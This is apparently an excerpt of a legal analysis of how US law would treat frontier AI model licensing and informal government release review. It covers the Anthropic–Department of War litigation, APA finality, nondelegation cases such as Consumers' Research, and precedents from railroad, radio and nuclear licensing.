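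A court would probably care more about whether OpenAI could lawfully have launched without approval, which the order did not prohibit. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the administration could not have made the review compulsory without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Calling the review voluntary therefore protects the order from that challenge, but it also makes each request under it harder to challenge.

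### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most instructive litigation so far concerned government procurement, not a license to release a model. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its contractual restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it publicly refused on 26 February.

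On 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from certain defense work. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public.

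Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers social media posts and the designation under section 3252 of title 10. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, covers the exclusion under section 4713 of title 41, which only that appeals court may review. The two courts disagreed on almost every issue they both decided.

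| Anthropic's claim | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won: its public criticism was a substantial motive | Lost: the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
| Due process | Won: it got no notice or hearing beforehand | Lost: it got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |
| Action outside the statute | Won | Lost, with one judge dissenting |
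| Arbitrary and capricious decision | Won: the reasons were implausible and looked like a pretext | Lost: the department had ample support |
| Agency orders without legal authority, APA section 558(b) | Won against nine agencies; lost against the rest | Not at issue |
| President acted beyond his powers | Lost | Not at issue |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the split. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The California judge read this as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. That wording much more easily covers a company that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit relied on the fact that Claude had refused government users more than once.

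Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A licensing criterion that borrowed the phrase "otherwise manipulate" would probably create the same uncertainty.

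The two courts split over speech while looking at the same few weeks, so statutory wording does not explain their disagreement. The California judge stressed the timing and language of the posts, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The D.C. Circuit majority looked further back. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Judge Gregory Katsas points out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and that the department had still awarded it a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department acted only when the negotiations failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the statute did not authorize the exclusion, and she did not reach the speech claim.

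On due process, the California judge had a concrete reason for wanting a hearing first. The government's four-page risk memo assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence was that it cannot access a deployed model, and it could have explained this quickly if asked. The same sort of mistake could easily happen in an informal review of a new model.

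The case was still open in November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the judge ruled that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, though the department may still stop using Claude by ordinary means. The government had already appealed her preliminary injunction of 26 March, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

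### What a developer could challenge

Suppose the applicant shows its model to the government under the framework. The NSA designates it a covered frontier model, and an official calls to ask for another month before public release.

An APA suit requires final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's two-part test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and the action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion about protecting fish from a water project. The opinion was formally only advice to another agency, but it passed the test because it changed the legal conditions under which that agency could operate the project.

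The NSA's designation passes the first part because the director has reached a decision. It probably fails the second because it places no additional legal duty on the developer of a covered model. The telephone call fails both parts because the official is still considering the model and the applicant may lawfully say no.

An informal decision can still be final. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth's post barring business with Anthropic was final agency action because it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and left nobody a choice. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant it literally. The judge replied that courts could never review unlawful actions if a lack of authority made them unreviewable. But she found no final action by five agencies, including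 NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that their steps to stop using Claude were more than interim. An applicant could therefore probably challenge an agency's refusal to allow a model's release, but not its statement that it needs more time.

An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received looks final enough for APA review, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for such controls, exempts actions under it from that review. A developer would have mostly constitutional claims left.

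APA review also depends on who makes the decision. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the APA. It also held that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final, because the President could still change the figures before sending them to Congress. If the NSA only advised and the President decided whether GPT-5.6 could launch, OpenAI might have no APA claim against either of them. Plaintiffs usually avoid this problem by suing the agencies that carry out the President's instruction, as Anthropic did. That works less well when the instruction is a request to the developer, because the agencies then have nothing to carry out.

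Outside the APA, a developer could argue that officials acted without legal power. In the classic example, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Anthropic made this argument against the President's directive and lost. The California judge cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), under which a claim that the President exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. The judge also found that a few passing references to procurement law did not show that the President lacked the power.

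A ban on releasing a model should be easier to challenge than that directive. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but no comparable freedom to decide what a company may sell to others. An agency that claimed such a power under an old statute would also face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast significance. The argument does not apply if the government merely asks a company not to release a model.

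The remaining route is informal coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, mentioned possible prosecution, and had police officers call to ask what the distributors had done about them. The state argued that the commission, which had no power to ban a book, was only giving advice. The Supreme Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and held it unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed, explaining that officials may try to persuade but may not threaten adverse action in order to punish or suppress speech.

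These cases fit the telephone call better than anything in the APA, because the developer does not need a formal decision to sue. But they protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. An official worried about a model's cyberattack score is also not trying to suppress a view. The developer's claim would be much stronger if officials wanted the model to give different political answers, or held it back after the developer had criticized them. Even then, the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that the government could argue it acted because the developer refused its terms, regardless of the developer's public statements.

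### Speed without a decision

Informal review is at least quick. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch 12 days after the limited preview began, while the bank applicants in *Camp v. Pitts* waited years for a ruling. Officials can also change the cyber benchmark as soon as models improve, without notice and comment. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration says the framework balances American leadership in AI with concern for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A developer on good terms with the government may well prefer a month of telephone calls to a formal application.

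It would probably change its mind after a refusal. The applicant in the licensing example at least had a short letter and a statutory criterion to compare it with. Under the framework, a refused applicant might have neither, and it could not count on a court to pause the government's action quickly. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion during the case, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war.

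Several critics therefore want Congress to legislate. Conner would give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for a statute that defines each agency's role and puts CAISI, not the intelligence agencies, in charge of evaluation. The MONITOR Act would replace voluntary review with required approval. In the meantime, an applicant's surest way to get a decision it could challenge is to announce a release date and see whether the government forbids it, which few companies would want to try after what happened to Fable and Mythos.

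## How much Congress must decide itself

The applicant's most ambitious argument is that the licensing statute is unconstitutional because Congress gave the agency too little direction. This argument would probably lose, because the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But it also affects how courts read a vague criterion, and it is more likely to succeed against a statute that gives power to a private body.

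### From legislative power to an intelligible principle

Justice Elena Kagan restated the nondelegation doctrine in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). With the reasoning of some older cases filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers herein granted" to Congress.
2. Congress may not transfer those powers to anyone else.
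3. No statute can settle every case in advance, so the officials who carry it out must use some judgment. In doing so, they execute the law and do not make it.
4. If Congress leaves so much open that the officials have no policy of Congress's to carry out, they are making the law themselves.
5. A statute that gives an agency discretion is therefore valid only if it also gives enough guidance.

Most of the disagreement is about how much guidance is enough, which Justice Antonin Scalia called a question of degree.

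The Court's answer dates from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the President adjust it by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. Chief Justice William Howard Taft upheld the arrangement because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" the President had to follow. In later cases, the Court has looked for a general policy the agency must pursue and limits on its authority. It has also asked whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had obeyed.

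Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one, such as defining a country grain elevator. Frontier AI licensing is hard to place on that scale because it would directly bind only a handful of companies, but many businesses use their models.

### The two statutes that failed

Both 1935 cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the section at issue let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas. The subject was narrow, but Congress had not said when or why he should impose the ban. *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned the President's power to approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country. Here Congress had stated some aims, but they amounted to little more than rehabilitating and expanding the economy,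 and the power reached almost every business.

*Panama Refining* is the closer warning for an AI bill. Suppose Congress banned the release of any frontier model without the Secretary of Commerce's approval but did not say when the Secretary should grant it. The Secretary could then allow or forbid a release for any reason, much as the President could with the oil shipments in that case. A court would look for a guiding purpose elsewhere in the statute before striking down the ban, but Congress would be taking an unnecessary risk by relying on the court to find one.

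### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a test that many more statutes would fail. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration requirements applied to sex offenders whose crimes predated it. The Supreme Court affirmed the conviction of Herman Gundy, one of those offenders, for failing to register, but only four justices joined the opinion that found enough guidance in the statute. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the Court's approach.

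Gorsuch (2019), in *Gundy v. United States*, objected that Congress had let the nation's chief prosecutor write his own criminal code for half a million people. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined his dissent. Gorsuch would let Congress do only these things, the first two in SCOTUSblog's summary:

- make the important policy decisions itself and leave the executive to "fill up the details";
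- prescribe a rule and leave the executive to find the facts that decide how it applies; or
- assign the other branches responsibilities that are not legislative, such as some matters of foreign affairs.

A ban on releasing a commercial product restricts private conduct, so it would be hard to defend as a non-legislative responsibility. A licensing statute would therefore have to leave the agency only details to fill in or facts to find, and deciding how safe a model must be does not seem to fit either category well.

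### The universal service charge

The expected revival of the nondelegation doctrine did not come. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) describes another bad year for the doctrine, six years after *Gundy* raised hopes of a revival. The Court upheld the telephone subsidy scheme at issue by six votes to three, and Roberts joined Kagan's majority.

Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share of revenue that they must pay:

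$$\text{contribution factor} = \frac{\text{projected expenses of the fund}}{\text{projected revenue of the carriers}}.$$

A carrier with $100 million in covered revenue pays $25 million at a factor of 25%, and may pass the cost on to its customers. Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. The nonprofit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers challenged the 25.2% factor for early 2022. They argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress must put a numerical limit on any tax an agency sets.

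Kagan replied that the Court had twice refused to make a special rule for taxes, and that requiring a number would endanger many other statutes, including those that fund bank regulators. She also doubted that a number would achieve much. If Congress capped the FCC's collections at $5 trillion, the FCC could still do almost as it liked.

The majority therefore looked at whether Congress had set a policy and boundaries. Congress had told the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for universal service. Kagan read that word as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC could not raise less or more than universal service needed. Congress had also named the beneficiaries and required services to be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

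The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, and the challengers argued that this let the FCC redefine it at will. Kagan thought some evolution was unavoidable, and the criteria stayed the same while the technology changed. Congress can therefore tell an agency to replace outdated AI tests as models improve, provided that Congress specifies what the tests must establish.

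The FCC won but was left with less discretion than it had claimed. Congress had told it to "consider" the criteria for services, and for nearly two decades the FCC had said that a service need not meet them all. The majority held that a service must meet every criterion. Gorsuch called this rewriting the statute to save it, and on the ordinary meaning of "consider" he has a point. The applicant could likewise ask a court to read the public-interest wording (A) narrowly rather than strike it down, so that the agency may not refuse a license over jobs or electricity prices.

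### The separate opinions

In a dissent joined by Thomas and Alito, Gorsuch wrote that even under the existing test Congress must set a tax rate or perhaps a cap. The contribution factor had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change to the statute. He argued that even a silly cap would be worth having, because members of Congress would have to explain their votes to constituents.

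The dissent's demand for a rate would not apply to licensing, because a license is not a tax, but two of its other points could. Gorsuch wrote that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when it tells an agency to regulate an entire industry. He also warned that a phrase with a settled meaning in one field may have none in another. He thought "public interest" had enough content for radio licensing because the government was dividing up a limited spectrum. Frontier AI has no comparable history to give the phrase a meaning.

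Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but added that the end of judicial deference to agencies and the rise of the major questions doctrine had eased many concerns about broad delegations. Notice & Comment calls these changes the most likely reason for the Court's fading interest in a stricter test. Kavanaugh also said that nondelegation has an even smaller role in national security. Government lawyers would surely quote that to defend an AI license, although treating every commercial release of a model as a security matter is a stretch.

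He was mainly concerned about agencies whose heads the President cannot remove at will, and suggested that the Court might apply a stricter version of the doctrine to them. The Court has since ruled against such job protections in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026). In *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, Somin (2026) raises the possibility that agencies designed to be independent are now unlawful altogether. A regulator inside the Commerce Department, as in the three main AI bills, would largely avoid both problems.

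### A refrigerant permit

Five weeks after *Consumers' Research*, a federal appeals court applied the decision to a scheme much closer to licensing. Congress had ordered an 85% cut by 2036 in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. No company may produce or consume them without an allowance, which the statute defines as a "limited authorization". Congress set the total for each year and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to divide it among companies. The EPA used past market share, and a small business called Choice argued that the EPA's discretion had no limits.

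In *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Pan (2025) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the statute "easily passes muster" because its text, structure and history showed that Congress wanted the EPA to follow its earlier programs for other refrigerants. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, 2026), which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it. An AI agency would have less support for its reading of a statute, since Congress has never established a program for licensing AI models that a court could use to fill gaps in the text.

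In the same case, an environmental group argued that Choice had nothing to gain by winning, because if no allowances could be issued, the ban on operating without one would stop everybody. Pan answered that if the power to allocate allowances was invalid, the ban was too. By the same reasoning, a court that struck down an AI licensing criterion would probably strike down the licensing requirement too, and the applicant could release its model.

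### The four wordings under both tests

| Wording | Majority's test | Gorsuch's test |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Public interest | Probably valid, if the rest of the statute supplies a purpose | Probably invalid |
| (B) Adequate protection | Valid | Uncertain |
| (C) Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Valid | Probably invalid |
| (D) Fixed numerical test | Valid | Valid, if Congress sets the scores |

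These are predictions, since no court has considered such a statute. The public-interest wording depends most on the rest of the statute. The Supreme Court reads "public interest" in light of a statute's purposes, not as a reference to the general welfare, so a law about catastrophic risk would give the phrase a fairly definite meaning. Under Justice Gorsuch's approach, the agency would still be making the central policy choice.

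The adequate-protection wording (B) resembles a standard the Court upheld in 2001, which has the EPA set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". Congress has chosen the goal, and the agency must grant the license once protection is adequate, so it cannot keep raising its demands indefinitely. Gorsuch might accept this if he regarded the level of protection as a detail, but he might equally say that the level is the whole dispute, as it is for the applicant.

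The balancing test (C) is more specific than the public-interest wording, and the majority had no constitutional objection to agencies balancing competing goods. But Gorsuch complained that this can be like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Comparing medical discoveries with a small chance of mass casualties illustrates the difficulty well.

The fixed test (D) fits his category of fact-finding almost perfectly, but only if Congress writes the scores into the statute. If the agency chooses them, it is making the policy decision. Kagan's $5 trillion example also shows that a number in a statute can fail to limit an agency's power. If Congress set a score that every frontier model would fail and let the agency waive it at will, the agency would have as much power as it would with no test.

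### Additions that would help

A purpose clause is the easiest protection to add, especially for the public-interest wording. It should name the danger that Congress wants to prevent, since a general aim such as "promoting safe and beneficial AI" would limit the agency little more than the statutory aims in *Schechter* did. Definitions of harm limit discretion more. If the statute sets a numerical threshold for deaths or damage, a court can see that an agency has gone too far when it refuses a license over a model's effect on employment. Requiring a minimum probability of harm would narrow the agency's discretion further.

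Listing factors in the statute helps if Congress makes clear how the agency must use them. Given the dispute over "consider", drafters should specify whether an applicant must satisfy every factor or the agency may let strength on one factor make up for weakness on another.

Congress can also limit who needs a license, which avoids the almost unlimited reach of the codes in *Schechter*. The July FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending are a useful example. In the House text, the Under Secretary may raise them by regulation but may not lower them to cover more companies, and must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models stay outside the act until Congress amends it.

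### When a private body has the power

If a private verifier helps decide an application, the private nondelegation doctrine applies in addition to the intelligible principle requirement. The doctrine requires the government to keep control of any private body it uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine mainly to two cases about the coal industry.

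The statute in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let large coal producers and miners negotiate wages and hours that bound everyone else in their district. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that it violated the smaller producers' right to due process. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

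*Consumers' Research* included a similar challenge, because a private company makes the financial projections behind the contribution factor. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped those projections. The majority held that it was enough that the projections could not take effect without the FCC's approval, even if the FCC gave it freely. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine has any basis in the Constitution's text.

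Federal appeals courts now disagree about the limits of this rule in cases on horse racing. Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, propose rules on doping and track safety and help enforce them under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the Authority lacks the final say, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional in June 2026. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* quotes the court's objection that the Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue "all without the FTC's say-so".

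The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about the value of reviewing a penalty after it is imposed. The FTC can reverse a penalty, but the penalty normally takes effect at once, and the Fifth Circuit thought some people would settle before the FTC looked at their case. The Sixth Circuit was satisfied that the FTC could review penalties and could make rules requiring the Authority to get permission first. Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court for review, and the Congressional Research Service described their petitions as pending in early September 2026. Supreme Court Report lists another petition on whether Congress had to follow the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers when it gave the Authority these powers.

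Relying on an AI verifier should be constitutional under *Consumers' Research* if the verifier only advises the agency, even if the agency always follows its advice. An applicant would have a much stronger constitutional challenge if a negative report alone blocked the license. A right to appeal to the agency might not cure the problem, because the model would stay off the market during the appeal. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits would probably disagree about whether the appeal was enough. The July FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, which addresses the concern in *Carter Coal* about companies regulating their rivals but does not settle whether the verifier or the agency makes the final decision.

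Congress can avoid most of this risk by requiring the agency to issue every grant and denial itself, even when it is late. The FCC's contribution factor is "deemed approved" after 14 days, but the Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the private company's figures and set the factor. If a verifier's favorable report automatically became a license when the agency missed its deadline, the license might take effect without any official having reviewed the report.

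## Broad licensing standards that courts have upheld

Predicting how courts would treat the four wordings depends on how they have treated older licensing laws, and the most useful of these are the laws for railroads, radio and nuclear plants. In the railroad and radio cases, the Supreme Court decided whether "public interest", the phrase in wording (A), was too vague to be constitutional. The nuclear cases concern "adequate protection", the phrase in wording (B), but the courts decided only what the agency could do under that phrase. These cases are therefore indirect evidence that the phrase is constitutional, and are more useful for predicting what it would mean in an AI statute.

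### Railroad leases

The Transportation Act of 1920 let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) approve one railroad's acquisition of control over another if it believed this would "be in the public interest". The U.S. Supreme Court case *New York Central Securities Corporation v. United States* (1932) concerned the New York Central Railroad's plan to lease two railroads that it already controlled as majority shareholder, so that it could change routes and run them more cheaply. The ICC approved the leases on condition that the company first offer to buy several short lines.

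A minority shareholder sued, arguing that Congress had given the ICC no "intelligible principle" to follow and that the act had conflicting aims, because one paragraph protected competition between railroads while another lifted the antitrust laws. An AI developer whose license depended on a public-interest standard could make a similar argument if the statute required the agency to promote both safety and American leadership.

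Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes thought the shareholder was wrong to read "public interest" as a general reference to public welfare. Earlier railroad laws had mainly targeted abuses such as excessive rates, but Congress passed the 1920 act to secure adequate transportation. The Supreme Court held that "public interest" in that act meant adequate service, economy and efficiency, and the best use of railroad facilities. The ICC had been dealing with those questions for years. The condition about the short lines was also lawful, because the ICC had found that an adequate transportation system needed them.

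Hughes also wrote both of the 1935 opinions that struck down delegations, so he took the nondelegation doctrine seriously. He upheld the railroad act because he could find a definite purpose in it, which he could not find in the New Deal statute.

### Radio stations

Congress first required radio licenses in 1912, but it gave the Secretary of Commerce no useful ground for refusing one. One court held that he could not refuse a qualified applicant whose station would interfere with others. In 1926, another held that he could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours. He gave up regulating, and almost 200 new stations went on the air in under eight months, on whatever frequencies they chose. If an AI bill required a license but set no criterion for granting one, a court might likewise conclude that the agency has to license every applicant.

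The Radio Act of 1927 set "public convenience, interest, or necessity" as the licensing standard, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933). The commission had granted a Gary, Indiana, station's application for a frequency that two Chicago stations were using, and had ended the Chicago stations' licenses. The appeals court ruled for the Chicago stations, which it thought served the public at least as well.

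Hughes, writing for the Court again, sided with the commission. He denied that the standard gave it unlimited power, because the commission had to interpret the words in light of their context, the nature of radio transmission and the quality of the services on offer. It could also consider a fair division of stations among the states. This guidance was enough to make the standard lawful.

Congress kept the criterion in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). After a long investigation, the FCC decided that the national networks had too much control over local stations. NBC and CBS contracts, for example, bound a station for five years but let the network leave on a year's notice. The FCC adopted rules denying a license to any station with such a contract.

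In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), usually called *NBC*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two arguments from the networks. The networks argued that the FCC was only supposed to stop stations from interfering with each other, and that the "public interest" standard was unconstitutionally vague if it also covered business contracts.

Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the FCC had to choose. If two applicants were both technically and financially qualified, it had to compare the service each would give to listeners. Congress had told the FCC to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio", and that goal guided the comparison. Frankfurter saw no need for Congress to list every practice the FCC could address, because the field was "both new and dynamic" and a list would have fixed the agency's powers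 while the industry kept changing.

He treated the network rules as the FCC's attempt to say concretely what the public interest required. A station owner could read them and learn which contract terms would cause the station to lose its license. The FCC still had to decide each application under the statute, and it could change its approach if the rules worked badly.

Published rules of this kind help an agency in court, but they cannot make up for a statute that gives no guidance. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), an air-quality case, the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by limiting its own power. An AI agency's rules would help show what a valid criterion means in practice, but Congress would still have to make the criterion valid in the statute.

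Justice Frank Murphy dissented in *NBC*. He accepted that the FCC needed discretion to choose among applicants, but Congress had never mentioned network contracts, and he thought a matter of such "scope and importance" deserved explicit mention. He would have required a "clear mandate" before letting the FCC reshape an industry through its licensing power. His reasoning is much like today's major questions doctrine, so an AI agency should not assume that a modern court would read its powers as broadly as Frankfurter read the FCC's. Refusing a license for a dangerous model would be legally safer than using license conditions to reorganize the cloud computing business.

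### Nuclear plants

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to find that a reactor's operation would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The first contested license led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The company wanted to build a reactor of a relatively new type on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The AEC's advisory committee was noncommittal about the reactor's safety.

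The AEC issued a provisional construction permit anyway, and three labor unions objected. They argued that it could not let construction begin until it had found that the finished plant would be safe. The act did not specify what the AEC had to find at the construction stage, so both sides turned to the AEC's published regulation. It set out two steps:

1. Before construction, the AEC needed enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could operate at the site without undue risk.
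2. Before operation, it needed reasonable assurance that the final design would not endanger the public.

The Court upheld the permit. Justice William Brennan thought the two steps made sense for a technology in which a seemingly insoluble problem might be solved during construction. He gave weight to the AEC's reading of a new statute and to the fact that a joint committee of Congress had repeatedly heard about the practice without asking for a change.

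The unions worried that, in practice, nobody would dare to refuse an operating license once the company had spent heavily on the plant. Brennan answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC could not consider the investment. Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, found this unrealistic. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, part of its fuel melted, though without a significant release of radiation.

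Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar sequence for frontier AI, with one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. *Power Reactor* suggests that a court would accept this sequence, and that a developer refused at the second stage could not use the money it had spent on training as an argument for approval. Douglas's worry about wasted investment also applies to AI.

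The D.C. Circuit case *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) concerned which dangers the AEC had to consider when licensing reactors. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected to two reactors about 25 miles south of the city and wanted the AEC to consider the possibility of an attack from Cuba. The AEC refused to hear evidence on the subject and adopted a rule that applicants did not have to design their plants against enemy attack.

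Judge Carl McGowan called the act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency. He found that Congress had been worried about industrial accidents, and saw no sign that it had meant "the health and safety of the public" to cover foreign bombs. Its concern for "the common defense and security" was with matters such as diverted nuclear material and leaked secrets. The AEC had never required protection against attack, and had practical reasons not to, because a power company cannot predict a foreign enemy's weapons decades ahead and defending the country is the military's job. McGowan therefore held that an applicant had to prove the plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against an enemy state.

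A frontier AI developer could try to draw a similar line between a model's own failures and its misuse by criminals, arguing that its model is safe in ordinary use and that the police should deal with anyone who spends days extracting a laboratory procedure from it. But *Siegel* allowed the agency to exclude a danger without requiring it to do so. The argument would also fail if the statute defined catastrophic risk to include help with biological weapons, as the July FRONTIER Act does. The argument has a better chance on theft of the model, because a statute that required "adequate protection" without mentioning foreign intelligence services would let an agency decide that some attackers are beyond what a private company can reasonably resist.

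In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit settled what role cost plays in the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, had adopted a rule on when existing plants must add safety features. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule, which allowed the NRC to weigh costs when it redefined adequate protection.

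Judge Abner Mikva divided the NRC's powers into two tiers. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it, regardless of cost. It may then order further safety measures under a different section of the act, weighing their costs and benefits. Mikva acknowledged that the meaning of "adequate protection" is not self-evident and that it does not require zero risk, but the NRC could not lower the level of protection because safety was expensive. He relied partly on an earlier AEC decision that needing a plant's electricity does not make the plant safer.

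The court struck down the rule but left the statutory standard in place. In 1988 the NRC issued a new version that excluded cost from decisions about adequate protection. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records that the D.C. Circuit upheld it.

If a court read an AI statute the same way, the adequate-protection wording (B) and the balancing test (C) could produce opposite results on the same evidence. Suppose an applicant's model would greatly speed up drug discovery but its safeguards fell just short of adequate protection. The applicant might get a license under the balancing test because of the drug benefits, which would be irrelevant under the adequate-protection wording. Congress should also think before copying both tiers, because the power to demand more than adequate protection would let the agency keep adding requirements, and developers would lose one of the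 main advantages of wording (B).

### Purposes an agency may not add

A statute's purpose both defines and limits what "public interest" means in it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the NAACP and other groups had asked the commission to forbid job discrimination by the electricity and gas companies it regulated. The commission replied that it had no such power. The NAACP argued that the commission's statutes referred many times to the public interest, and that ending discrimination clearly served it.

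Justice Potter Stewart agreed that the goal was valuable but disagreed about the commission's power. He wrote that the phrase is "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". Congress had passed these statutes to secure plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices, so the commission could consider discrimination only where it affected prices. For example, if a company had to give back pay to workers it had wrongly refused to hire, the commission should stop the company from passing that cost on to customers.

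Stewart noted that the FCC had rules on employment at radio and television stations, which could be justified because the FCC had to make sure that programs reflected the tastes and views of minority groups. Employment rules therefore fell within the FCC's public interest standard, though not within the other agency's.

*NAACP* is the best authority for reading the public-interest wording (A) to exclude job losses when the statute is about catastrophic risk. The agency could still consider layoffs that affected safety, such as the dismissal of a developer's security staff. But the limit depends on the statute's purposes, so if Congress added "protecting American workers" to them, the agency could refuse a license over lost jobs.

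### How far the analogy reaches

The courts relied on much the same materials in all of these cases. An AI statute could supply some of them, but others would take time to develop.

| Source of meaning | Railroads | Radio | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the statute | Adequate transportation | Wider and more effective use of radio | Public safety in a new private industry | Preventing catastrophe, if Congress writes it in |
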